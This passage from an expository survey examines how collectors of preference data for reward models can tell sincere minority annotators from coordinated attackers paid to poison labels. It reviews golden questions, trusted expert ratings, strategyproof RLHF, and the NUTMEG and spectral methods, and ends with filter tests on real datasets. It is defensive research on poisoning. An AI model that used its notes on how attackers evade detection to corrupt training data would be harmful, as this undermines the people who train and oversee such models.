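- The features vary freely over a range around zero. If long responses were always the cautious ones, the data could not separate a taste for length from a taste for caution.
- The prompts and responses that people see do not depend on their preferences.

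The paper also shows that two-way comparisons can suffice if each person answers many varied ones, which the survey's statement leaves out. Annotators in preference datasets usually label more than one comparison, so the negative result does not rule out finding groups among them. But the number of comparisons needed per person grows with the number of features, and few people would label enough for a reward model with thousands.

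Chidambaram and colleagues compared choices between two options with choices among three, using three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice, and a clustering method trained a separate language model for each type it found. For each of the two opposites, the best model predicted preferences with 58% accuracy when users chose among three options. With two options, accuracy was 52% for one and 55% for the other. The third personality did slightly better with two options (65% against 63%). Models trained on much more data with the true types known reached 71% to 77%, so adding a third option closed only part of the gap.

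Identifying a type does not show that its members are sincere. Attackers who follow one instruction would appear as a type of their own.

### Questions with verifiable answers

Telling projects S and P apart requires information from outside the labels. The easiest kind to obtain is a question whose answer the collector already knows. Liu and colleagues propose using such "golden questions" as checks. Their answers must be nearly certain, because if careful annotators would split evenly on a question, a response to it would not show whether someone chose thoughtfully or at random. The questions resemble ordinary comparisons so that annotators don't save their effort for the checks.

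To find candidate golden questions, Liu and colleagues used a reward model and kept the comparisons on which it was most certain. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons. They then tested 90 paid annotators, giving some these golden questions and others explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed every check were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than those who failed at least one, and the difference was larger with golden questions. Measuring this accuracy requires a reference label for each comparison, however, so a careful annotator with unusual values could count as inaccurate.

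Golden questions test attention because their answers depend little on values, so a careful attacker passes them as easily as the honest minority. They can therefore remove spammers and careless annotators without harming the minority, but they cannot distinguish project S from project P.

The selected questions can still test values by accident. A reward model trained mostly on majority labels may assign high confidence to a comparison on which a minority sincerely disagrees. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the questions, and it would help if those experts came from different groups.

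Questions with verifiable answers on the disputed topic could reveal a clumsy attacker. Someone paid to reverse every comparison about religion might also prefer a response that gets the date of a festival wrong, whereas most sincere dissenters would not. This works only until the attacker learns to answer factual questions correctly.

The test can be fairly short. With ten questions, someone who tosses a coin has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right, while an annotator who is right 95% of the time has a 91% chance. But Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set. They also show that when annotators earn a bonus for passing, adding questions reduces the company's loss slowly. Annotators reduce their effort until they only just pass, and the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for $n$ questions,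 so using four times as many questions cuts it by only a little more than half.

### Trusted ratings

The collector can also have a trusted expert label some of the ordinary comparisons. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of an annotator's labels to judge that person's effort, because most comparisons were close calls. If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert would have to check a few hundred of them every week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with that many expert hours could have the experts do the labelling.

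Their formula also shows what happens to a minority. An annotator who tries on a share $\eta$ of comparisons agrees with the expert with probability

$$\tfrac12+2\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12),$$

where $p$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert choose the first response. Liu and colleagues use the whole population's preference for $p$. For a minority member on a divisive item, the group's own figure of 0.05 is more realistic. If the expert shares the majority's values, with $p_e=0.95$, someone who always tries agrees with the expert 9.5% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time. Repeating questions to the same annotator avoids this problem and needs no expert.

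Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a manager can get by with a fixed number of trusted ratings in total, instead of a number for each annotator. In their setting, raters score the quality of items between 0 and 1. A share $\alpha$ of them are reliable, and the rest may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The manager wants to find the best share $\beta$ of the items and will accept a loss of $\varepsilon$ in their average quality. In the basic version, with as many items as raters, the method succeeds with probability at least 99% if the number of ratings from each rater ($k$) and from the manager ($k_0$) are at least of the order of

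$$k\gtrsim\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4},\qquad k_0\gtrsim\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Neither number depends on how many raters there are. The method relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing, so that they form one large cluster. At most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters of that size can exist, and the method uses the manager's ratings to choose which one to trust.

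If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the trusted ratings are necessary. Without them, dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' ratings but shuffle the items, and nothing in the data would show which cluster was the original. Projects S and P have the same kind of symmetry.

To select the best half of the items with $\varepsilon=0.1$ when 80% of raters are reliable, the formulas require about 640 ratings by the manager and 39,000 by each rater, up to unspecified constant factors. If only 20% of raters are reliable, the requirement for each rater rises to 2.5 million. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's is close to the minimum. The theorem is more useful as evidence that a small amount of trusted work can be enough than as a plan for a real project.

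By definition, "reliable" raters must rank items in roughly the same order as the manager. Someone who sincerely ranks them differently is grouped with the attackers as a rater who "may behave arbitrarily". A manager with majority values would therefore reject the dissenting fifth in both projects. Trusted ratings of this kind determine whose values count, but they don't show whether the dissenters are sincere.

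To learn whether a minority view is sincere, the collector could interview a random sample of the population the annotators come from, verifying each person's identity and asking them several questions on the disputed topic. If a fifth of that population really hold the view, the chance that none of 20 people interviewed hold it is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, so 20 interviews may be enough to show whether the view exists. If only 2% hold it, the same confidence requires about 230 interviews.

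Interviewing a sample of the population would not show which annotators are sincere, because attackers can give the same answers as a real minority. But if 20% of annotators dissent and only 10% of the sample does, the data collector could reduce the dissenters' total weight to 10% without deciding which of them are sincere. This adjustment makes sense only if the annotators should mirror that population, and people who sign up for annotation work may differ from it for innocent reasons.

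### Account records and stated reasons

The proof covers only labels, so it does not apply to timing and account records. Twenty accounts that were opened on the same afternoon, share payment details and dissent on the same topic would be strong evidence of coordination. These records cost little to keep, but they intrude on privacy and can mislead, because members of a real minority may also live in the same region, use the same internet provider or hear about the work from one another. Response times mainly expose people who answer without reading, and a paid annotator can wait before answering.

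The collector could also ask annotators to explain their choices. A sincere dissenter should be able to explain a choice by referring to the two responses, and different people's explanations should vary. At half a minute each, explaining 100 divisive comparisons takes each annotator 50 minutes, and somebody then has to read the explanations. Explanations are also weaker evidence than they once were, because an attacker can have a language model write plausible and varied ones.

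### Rules that nobody gains by gaming

A collector who can't identify attackers can instead try to remove the incentive to submit false labels. Incentives matter for honest minorities too, because people may exaggerate values they sincerely hold. Under reliability weighting, a minority could also gain by deliberately siding with the majority on some items. In the earlier example, with a fifth of the items divisive, three minority votes lost to two majority votes. If all minority members sided with the majority on three fifths of the divisive items, their scores would rise from 0.77 to 0.88. Three of their votes would then narrowly beat two majority votes on the divisive items they cared about most.

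Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much social welfare is lost by preventing such gaming. Each of $k$ annotators has a reward function, a weighted sum of known features of a response. An annotator's utility is the average reward that the trained model's responses earn under that function. Social welfare is the mean utility of all $k$ annotators, and a model's suboptimality is how far its welfare falls below the highest possible. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever expect to gain by labelling according to false preferences, whatever the others do.

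In a small example from the paper, an annotator gains by misreporting preferences. Annotator 1 cares only about the first of two features, and annotator 2 only about the second. Response A has features (½, ½) and response B has (¾, 0). With honest labels, the method chooses A, which has a total reward of 1 against ¾ for B, and annotator 1 gets ½. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, A's apparent total falls to ½, below B's ¾, so the method chooses B and annotator 1 gets ¾.

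The main theorem is that any strategyproof method has a worst-case expected suboptimality of at least $(k-1)/k$, where $k$ is the number of annotators and an annotator's favourite response has a reward of 1. With five annotators, the worst-case loss is at least 0.8 out of a possible 1, however many labels are collected.

The proof turns an election into a training problem with one prompt, where each candidate is a response. A voter's first choice gets a reward of 1, the second choice slightly less than 1, and all others almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule either always follows the same voter or allows at most two of the candidates to ever win.

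Both kinds of rule can produce very low welfare. A dictator's favourite may be worthless to everyone else, while the others all share a favourite that the dictator ranks second. The dictator's choice then yields a welfare of $1/k$, whereas the shared favourite would have yielded almost 1. A rule limited to two candidates fails when everybody considers those two nearly worthless. Picking at random among dictators and fixed pairs does not help when each voter has a different favourite but all agree on the second choice.

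Kleine Buening and colleagues then propose a method that avoids this result by adding an assumption. It estimates each annotator's feature weights separately, with a margin of error. It takes the median weight for each feature across annotators and trains the model to do well even under the least favourable weights within the margins. Someone who wants more of a feature than the median annotator cannot raise the median by exaggerating. An annotator can still gain only from estimation error, and that gain shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, for $d$ features and $n$ labels per person, if those labels cover the possible responses well.

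The added assumption is that the model can adjust its average level of each feature independently of the others. The election in the proof violates it, because choosing one candidate more often means choosing another less often. Real features can conflict in the same way. For example, a model that refuses more requests will usually complete fewer.

The median also limits the influence of a coordinated fifth and an honest fifth equally. Suppose 80% of annotators give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 20% give it −1. The average is −0.12, so avoiding the feature maximises welfare, but the median is 0.1, so the method pursues the feature. Adding annotators in the same proportions does not change this. The paper's guarantee that welfare approaches the optimum assumes that the median is close to the average, which is plausible when opinions spread evenly around the middle. That assumption fails here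 because a small group feels much more strongly than everyone else.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often preferences resemble the bad examples. If annotators agree on most comparisons, even a dictator would usually choose well for everyone. The theorem also requires that nobody can ever gain by misreporting, while a collector might tolerate small gains or doubt that annotators know enough about each other to exploit the rule. A strategyproof method does not exclude attackers, because a paid annotator with no reason to exaggerate could still label as the payer wishes and be counted as one more annotator.

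*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two strategyproof rules that also follow everyone's wishes when all annotators agree. Both assume that the collector already knows each person's reported preferences, so they do not deal with noisy labels. One rule takes a separate vote on each choice the model will face. The other, random dictatorship, picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences throughout. If a fifth of the annotators disagree with everyone else on a choice, they always lose under simple majority voting but get their way with probability 20% under random dictatorship, whether they are sincere or paid to vote that way.

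## Simulations in which the minority's opinions are known

In a simulation, the experimenter decides what each annotator believes and how often each one ignores the item, so the cause of every dissenting label is known. With real annotators, nobody knows for certain which dissenting labels are sincere. The experimenter can fit a latent-truth model to the simulated labels and check whether it recovers the minority's opinions and whether its annotator scores track carefulness. Such a test can show that a model misreads honest dissent, but not how much of the dissent in a real dataset is honest, because the experimenter has assumed how the annotators behave.

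### One true label per group

Ivey and colleagues built NUTMEG by relaxing one assumption of MACE, the model that attributes every label either to a single truth or to spam. In NUTMEG each item has one true label per group, so a majority and a minority can both be right. The collector has to specify which group each annotator belongs to. The model then treats the labels as the outcome of three steps:

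1. Each item $i$ gets a group truth $T_{ig}$ for each group $g$, with all labels equally likely.
2. Each time annotator $j$ labels an item, a switch decides whether the annotator spams. The probability of spamming is $1-\theta_j$.
3. An annotator who is not spamming gives their own group's truth. One who is spamming picks a label according to a personal habit $\xi_j$, which is the same for every item.

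For an annotator in group $g$, the probability of giving label $k$ is therefore

$$P(y_{ij}=k\mid T_{ig})=\theta_j\,\mathbb{1}[T_{ig}=k]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(k).$$

As in MACE, $\theta_j$ measures annotator $j$'s competence. Its prior favors values near 0 or 1, since annotators tend to try either nearly always or rarely. In MACE, any dissent from the majority lowers an annotator's estimated competence, but in NUTMEG only disagreement with members of the same group does.

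NUTMEG draws the group truths independently, and no annotator belongs to two groups, so its likelihood is the product of the MACE likelihoods for each group's labels. In effect, fitting NUTMEG means fitting MACE to each group separately, with one extra step for items that nobody in a group has labelled. For such an item, NUTMEG finds other items that the missing group did label and on which the remaining groups have the same estimated labels as on this one. It then uses the missing group's average estimate on those items.

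Fitting each group separately keeps the majority's votes from overriding the minority's, but it also discards information. Suppose four careful majority members choose A and the only minority member who votes on the item chooses B. If the groups agree on nearly everything, B is probably a mistake. NUTMEG cannot account for this, because the majority's votes do not affect its estimate of the minority's truth on items where a minority member has voted.

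### What NUTMEG recovered

For their main experiment, Ivey and colleagues created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. They varied the share of divisive items from 0 to 1. Each annotator had its own spam rate, and the average rate ranged from 0 to 25%. When spamming, an annotator chose a label at random. To imitate crowdsourced data, they kept only five labels per item, or about 17 per annotator.

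The simulations compared NUTMEG with majority voting and four other latent-truth models: Dawid–Skene, MACE, Learning from Crowds and Bayesian Classifier Combination. These five methods infer one label per item, and all of them stayed accurate for the majority. Their errors about the minority grew as the groups disagreed more, which is almost true by definition, because a method that infers the majority's labels perfectly is right for the minority only on items where the groups agree. The more informative finding is that NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels at every level of disagreement, without becoming less accurate for the majority.

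However, NUTMEG had an advantage because only it received the group memberships. The comparison did not include a plain majority vote within each group, which would have used the same information. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the groups helps, but not how much the spam switch adds.

NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, which Ivey and colleagues attribute mainly to a shortage of labels. When each item has five labels and one fifth of annotators belong to the minority, about 33% of items have no minority label and another 41% have exactly one, which the model can't compare with any other minority label for that item. As average spam rose from 0 to 25%, minority accuracy fell by 4.22% on average.

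The shortage of labels can also cause the opposite mistake, where carelessness is treated as a minority opinion. At a spam rate of 25%, an annotator's label is wrong 12.5% of the time, because half of the random answers are right by luck. If that label is the group's only one, NUTMEG will usually treat it as the group's truth. Two groups that always agreed would then appear to differ on about one in eight of these items, and two that always disagreed would appear to agree on about one in eight. In the simulations, NUTMEG likewise overestimated the share of divisive items when it was very low and underestimated it when it was very high, and more spam made both errors worse.

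### Did the competence scores become fairer?

NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The correlations did not differ significantly between majority and minority members. Ivey and colleagues conclude that a data collector who relies on a traditional model may mistake good annotators who systematically disagree for low-quality ones.

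The higher correlation supports this, since NUTMEG ranks annotators by carefulness better than MACE does. Equal correlations in the two groups are limited evidence of fairness, because lowering every score in one group by the same amount would leave its correlation unchanged. In the earlier 80/20 example with a fifth of the items divisive, a careful minority member scores 0.77, and one who gives their group's answer only 75% of the time scores 0.65. Scores within the minority rise linearly with carefulness, so the correlation is perfect, yet the careful member's score is well below the majority's 0.95.

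Reliability filtering keeps annotators whose scores pass a threshold, so the level of the scores matters. The most direct check would be to compare the average estimated competence of equally careful minority and majority members, which the paper does not report. NUTMEG should do well on this comparison because its scores do not depend on agreement with the other group, but the published correlations don't establish that it does.

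### How many labels a minority needs

In a second experiment, Ivey and colleagues varied the size of the minority and the number of labels per item, while keeping the average spam rate at 10% and the share of divisive items at 20%. The table gives NUTMEG's accuracy in recovering the minority's labels for some combinations.

| Labels per item | 10% minority | 20% minority | 30% minority | 40% minority | 50% minority |
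|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A group that makes up 30% of annotators needs five labels per item to reach 92% accuracy, but a 10% group reaches only 89% even with fifteen. Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure that each group labels enough items, rather than buying more labels overall. If a collector can choose who labels what, assigning two or three minority members to every item costs far less than raising the total to fifteen or more labels per item.

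Only a fifth of the items are divisive, so a method that gave the minority the majority's label would be right 80% of the time if it inferred that label perfectly. NUTMEG falls below this baseline in four of the combinations. For a 10% minority, it needs nine labels per item to exceed the baseline, and for a 20% minority with five labels per item, it does so by only five percentage points. For a small minority with few labels, the majority's estimated truth may therefore represent the minority's opinions more accurately than the minority's own estimated truth does.

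Most of NUTMEG's errors about the minority's opinions come from items that no minority member labelled. With three labels per item and a 10% minority, these are about 73% of all items. NUTMEG should be right on about 95% of the others, because a single label is wrong 5% of the time when 10% of labels are spam. An overall accuracy of 62% therefore means that it is right on only about half of the items without a minority label, which is no better than chance. Copying the majority's label would be right on 80% of them. A data collector can avoid the problem by leaving these estimates out, as the researchers did when they trained models on real data.

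### A test on real ratings

For that test, Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset from *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023). Its annotators match the US population in sex, age and race. Two of its tasks are subjective. In one, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, and in the other, 506 people rated how polite 3,718 emails were. Both tasks used a scale from 1 to 5, which Ivey and colleagues reduced to two labels, one for ratings of 1 or 2 and the other for ratings of 3 or more.

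They divided the annotators by age, education, gender and race in turn, and ran NUTMEG on each division. They then trained a small language model to predict each group's label, with a separate output for each group. For comparison, they trained models with one output for everyone on labels from majority voting and from MACE, and a model with an output for each annotator. They tested the models on new annotators by measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's predicted probabilities and each group's votes, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

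On politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave significantly better predictions than all three alternatives when the groups were defined by age, education or gender, but not by race. On offensiveness, no method differed significantly from the others. Ivey and colleagues take this as a sign that offensiveness ratings in this dataset do not vary systematically by group. Reading the comments, they found disagreements that demographics would not predict, such as whether friendly swearing is offensive or a compliment is sarcastic.

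Pei and Jurgens's original analysis of the dataset complicates this interpretation. They found that Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than other racial groups did, and that people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. The differences were a few tenths of a point on the five-point scale, similar to those for politeness. But their regression adjusted for differences between comments, not between individual annotators, each of whom rated about 50 comments, so it probably overstates how certain the group differences are. The offensiveness task also had about half as many annotators as the politeness task and lower agreement among them, so a real but small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

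An earlier filter could have weakened the test by removing the people it was about. Pei and Jurgens used MACE in a pilot of the offensiveness task with eight participants and removed one whose competence was below 0.1, but they seem not to have filtered anyone this way after the pilot. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed datasets for records of spammers and left out POPQUORN because its creators had removed only one annotator. Removing one person out of almost 1,500 barely limits the test.

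More seriously, POPQUORN does not record which annotators were careless and has no answer key for any group. NUTMEG's better predictions of a group's votes are consistent with it having removed spam and kept honest dissent, but they do not show this directly. Part of the gain over majority voting and MACE may also come from giving each group its own output. Training the same model on a majority vote within each group would have separated the two effects.

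### Finding a minority in the covariances

NUTMEG requires group memberships, which a collector often lacks. Crowd-PrefRL, the method from Chhan and colleagues that found 40 dissenting users among 150, uses only the votes. It weights users with the spectral meta-learner, which Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) designed in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* to combine yes-or-no answers from advisers or algorithms of unknown accuracy.

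Code the two possible votes as +1 and −1, and let $a_i$ be user $i$'s balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. If users err independently once the true label is fixed, the covariance between the votes of users $i$ and $j$ is

$$q_{ij}=(1-b^2)(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1),$$

where $b$ is the difference between the shares of items whose true labels are +1 and −1. Accurate users covary strongly because they are following the same truth, while someone who votes at random has a covariance of zero with everybody.

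Each user's accuracy $a$ can be calculated from the covariances without an answer key. Suppose three users are right 90%, 90% and 70% of the time, and both labels are equally common. Then their values of $2a-1$ are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and the three covariances are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.32. The first user's value can be recovered from these covariances as $\sqrt{0.64\times0.32/0.32}=0.8$. With many users, the covariances between different users match the off-diagonal entries of a rank-one matrix, whose leading eigenvector has entries proportional to $2a_i-1$. The method weights each user's vote by the corresponding entry and takes the sign of the weighted sum as the label.

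These are the same linear weights that prevented the feedback loop in the example with panels of five. Parisi and colleagues derive them by approximating the log-odds weights for users who are only slightly better than chance. As in the Dawid–Skene model, the votes would fit equally well if everyone were wrong where they seemed right and right where they seemed wrong, so the method assumes that most users do better than chance.

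Chhan and colleagues first tested the reliability weights on crowds that shared one goal. They simulated groups of 7, 11 or 15 users who compared clips of a walking robot. The users' error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the range in an earlier study of human feedback. The weighted labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. The advantage was largest when some users were much more accurate than others. Robots trained on the weighted labels also performed better.

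A smaller version of the hopping-robot experiment shows when the weights distinguish a minority from the majority. Eleven users preferred clips in which the robot moved forward faster, and four preferred clips in which it jumped higher. The researchers trained the robot on the average of the two goals and stopped twice to have every user compare 100 pairs of clips. After 25,000 training steps, the robot tended to trade speed for height or height for speed, and the weights separated the groups at roughly zero. After 100,000 steps, the faster clips also had higher jumps, and the weights no longer separated the groups, as in the larger crowd.

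The four users' opinions had not changed. A crowd without visible groups may therefore have seen only responses that everyone likes or dislikes. Comparisons in which the two goals conflict would make the difference visible again.

The robot satisfied both groups because the experimenters, who knew both goals, trained it on both rather than on the crowd's weighted labels. With the early weights, the four users would have had almost no influence on those labels. The experiment therefore shows that Crowd-PrefRL can detect a minority, but not that training with it would satisfy that minority.

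### From cartel to minority

Parisi and colleagues had already analysed the effect of a group of users who follow a different target. They called such a group a cartel and described it as malicious, trying to steer the result away from the truth. They proved that one cartel gives the covariance matrix a second nonzero eigenvalue and conjectured that each further cartel adds another. Chhan and colleagues adopt the analysis but redefine a cartel as a minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's.

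The redefinition required no change to the mathematics. In the theorem, cartel members aim at a common target, and each errs independently around it. An honest minority whose members share a group truth meets the same condition. The word "malicious" describes the cartel's motive, which does not appear in any equation. This illustrates the earlier proof that labels alone cannot reveal intent.

The models also treat a cartel and an honest minority the same way. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, and the honest users have the larger sum of $(2a_i-1)^2$, the leading eigenvector gives every cartel member a weight of zero. The equivalent case for a minority is that half of the items are divisive ($d=0.5$), with the disagreements spread evenly over the two labels. The Dawid–Skene weights of the minority in the earlier example are then zero too. Parisi and colleagues present the result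 as robustness to attack. In one simulation, a cartel made up 20% of the crowd and the method still inferred almost all labels correctly, while majority voting did much worse. An honest minority of the same size, with the same voting pattern, would also have had no influence.

The minority's opinion is still in the data, even though its votes get zero weight. In this case the second eigenvector is zero for the majority and nonzero for the minority, so weighting votes by its entries would recover the minority's own answers. A collector who computes both eigenvectors can infer a label for each group. How the collector uses the second label depends on whether its supporters are sincere, which can't be determined from the eigenvectors.

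The leading eigenvector can follow the smaller group if its members are careful enough, because the sum of $(2a_i-1)^2$ over a group depends on its members' accuracy as well as their number. Suppose 80 majority members make errors 35% of the time and 20 minority members make errors 5% of the time, measured against their own group's truth. The sums are $80\times0.3^2=7.2$ and $20\times0.9^2=16.2$. If half the items are divisive, the method would follow the minority and ignore the majority. An honest minority could benefit from this, but so could a small, disciplined group of attackers in a careless crowd.

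When fewer items are divisive, a minority is harder to identify from its weights. Applying the theorem to equally careful groups of 80 and 20 with $d=0.2$ gives each minority member about 70% of a majority member's weight. If careful users err 15% of the time, a majority member who errs 25% of the time gets about the same weight as a careful minority member. A user's weight alone is then as ambiguous as a reliability score. The clear separation in the robot experiments depended on frequent disagreement between the groups.

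### What the simulated crowds leave out

All of these simulations assume that people within a group share one opinion. In NUTMEG's test data, every minority member who isn't spamming gives the same answer. Real groups are less uniform, and NUTMEG would underestimate the reliability of someone who disagrees with their own group, for the same reason that MACE underestimates the reliability of minority members. Dividing people into finer groups would reduce this problem but leave fewer labels for each group, and the accuracy table shows how quickly small groups end up with too few.

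The simulated groups are also unusually convenient. Ivey and colleagues supplied every simulated annotator's correct group, and Chhan and colleagues gave two sets of users goals that initially conflicted. Ivey and colleagues suggest that NUTMEG could work with groups inferred from the labels by clustering, but they did not test this. Demographic groups are easier to obtain, but the offensiveness results suggest that they may not match how people's opinions divide.

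Spammers in NUTMEG's simulations answer at random, whereas Fleisig and colleagues found that the real spammers who stand out tend to repeat the same answer. NUTMEG can represent this habit through $\xi_j$, but when a small group provides one or two labels per item, the model has little evidence to distinguish a spammer's habit from the group's opinion.

None of the simulations combines an honest minority with attackers who pose as its members. Parisi and colleagues simulated attackers without a minority, and the other two papers simulated minorities without attackers. The combination matters for NUTMEG because it estimates a separate truth for each group, so attackers need fewer accounts to outnumber the honest members of a small group. In its simulated crowd, they would need 31 accounts to outnumber the 30 honest minority members, but 121 to outnumber the majority. Even ten accounts claiming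 to belong to the minority could do damage, because with five randomly chosen annotators per item, they would be the only source of the minority's label on about 12% of items.

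## Tests on real annotators with identified spammers

To test a filter on real people, researchers need annotators already identified as spammers by other means. Fleisig and colleagues wanted to know whether common filters remove spammers or people who merely disagree. They needed datasets that had several annotators per item and still included the labels from known spammers, which collectors usually delete. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered met both requirements.

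In three of the rejected datasets, including POPQUORN, the creators had removed only one annotator. Others had once contained identified spammers, but the labels were no longer available. These included a 2011 set of preference tests and the language game whose players had confessed to spamming. Most of the rest had no record of spammers, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which developers use to train reward models.

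### The two datasets and their spammers

The first dataset, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 raters in the United States judge the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made the rater's overall rating of that reply "unsafe". The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

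The second dataset is a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about pay, privacy and the rejection of their work. It comes from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023). Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of the questions, which every respondent had answered on a rating scale, and counted 40 respondents as spammers. The questions ask for personal opinions, so they have no wrong answers.

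For the survey, two of the researchers identified spammers by reading the compulsory free-text answers. They rejected people who had copied the question, submitted the same text as another respondent or written something incoherent. They did not use the ratings. For DICES, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers first flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same answer or took an unusually short or long time. They then inspected those raters' answers by hand. Because disagreement helped determine who counted as a spammer, tests on DICES favour any filter that measures disagreement.

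The check may also have caught some honest raters. Aroyo and colleagues' counts before and after it show that they removed 14 of 61 men and 5 of 62 women, including 6 of 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. With 19 removals in total, some of these differences could be due to chance. The counts also don't show whether the men were less careful or judged the conversations differently. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work.

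Working time is not a reliable sign of effort either. In the survey, 41.5% of workers said they do other things until a task's minimum time has passed, and 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast.

Safety experts also labelled every conversation in DICES. They disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, and on 30% of all conversations they chose "unsafe" where the majority chose "safe". A rater who said "unsafe" on those conversations would match the experts but agree less with the crowd. On Coyne's extension account, where annotators stand in for the designers, that rater did a better job than those who said "safe".

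### Three ways of ranking annotators

Fleisig and colleagues gave each annotator a score and removed the $k$ lowest scorers as presumed spammers, for increasing values of $k$. At each step they checked how many of the removed people were marked as spammers, and compared the remaining labels with those of the known non-spammers. They did this with three kinds of score, and with random scores as a baseline.

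The first was MACE's competence $\theta_j$, the estimated probability that an annotator tries instead of spamming.

The second was average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa. For two annotators,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree. The term $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each person kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. If two raters each say "safe" on 60% of items and agree on 70%, then $p_e=0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$ and $\kappa=0.38$. An annotator's score is the average kappa with everyone else.

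CrowdTruth, the third method, was built for tasks on which people disagree. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) sets out two aims: ambiguous items should not make workers look bad, and bad workers should not make items look ambiguous. The method gives each item $u$ a quality score $UQS(u)$, which is high when people agree on it. A worker's quality is the product of two measures of agreement. Leaving out the terms that keep them between 0 and 1, they are

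$$WUA(i)=\sum_u \text{sim}(i,u)\,UQS(u),$$

$$WWA(i)=\sum_{j,u}\text{sim}(i,j,u)\,WQS(j)\,UQS(u),$$

with $WQS(i)=WUA(i)\times WWA(i)$. The first compares worker $i$ with the combined answers of everyone else, and the second compares worker $i$ with each other worker $j$. If everyone gives one label per item, $\text{sim}(i,j,u)$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ chose the same label and 0 otherwise. Because the scores depend on each other, the method recalculates them until they settle.

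*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) illustrates the effect with two items. In one, 19 of 20 workers choose A, and the worker who chooses B receives a heavy penalty. In the other, ten workers split evenly, and the penalty is lower. On the first pass, an item's quality is the share of pairs of workers who agree. This is 0.90 for the first item and 0.44 for the second, so the first item counts about twice as much.

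This helps workers on evenly split items, but it does little for a small minority. In the earlier crowd, an honest minority makes up 20% of workers and a fifth of the items are divisive. If nobody makes mistakes, a divisive item has a quality of $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, so it counts about two thirds as much as a unanimous one. After the first pass, a minority member's quality is 0.79 and a majority member's is 0.97. Their rates of agreement with the majority label would be 0.80 and 1.00, nearly the same relative gap.

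### What the filters removed

Fleisig and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of annotators whom a filter classified correctly. A filter that removes nobody classifies every non-spammer correctly, which gives it 85% accuracy on DICES and 81% on the survey. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a non-spammer subtracts one, so a filter beats this baseline only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

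| | DICES-350 | Worker survey |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as spammers | 19 of 123 (15%) | 40 of 207 (19%) |
| MACE and kappa | Beat removing nobody while they remove under 10%; best at 2–4% | Never beat removing nobody |
| CrowdTruth | Quickly falls below removing nobody | Never beats removing nobody |
| Error in the average labels | Rises much faster with CrowdTruth than with the others | Changes little below 5% removed, then rises with all three |
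| Standard deviation of the labels | Falls with CrowdTruth only | Falls with all three |

On DICES, the best setting removes between two and five people. Even if all five were spammers, 14 of the 19 spammers would remain in the data. On the survey, at least half of the people removed were honest at every cutoff and with every method. Part of this difference may come from how spammers were marked, since disagreement counted against raters on DICES but not against survey respondents. A filter also has only 16 answers per person on the survey, compared with 350 on DICES.

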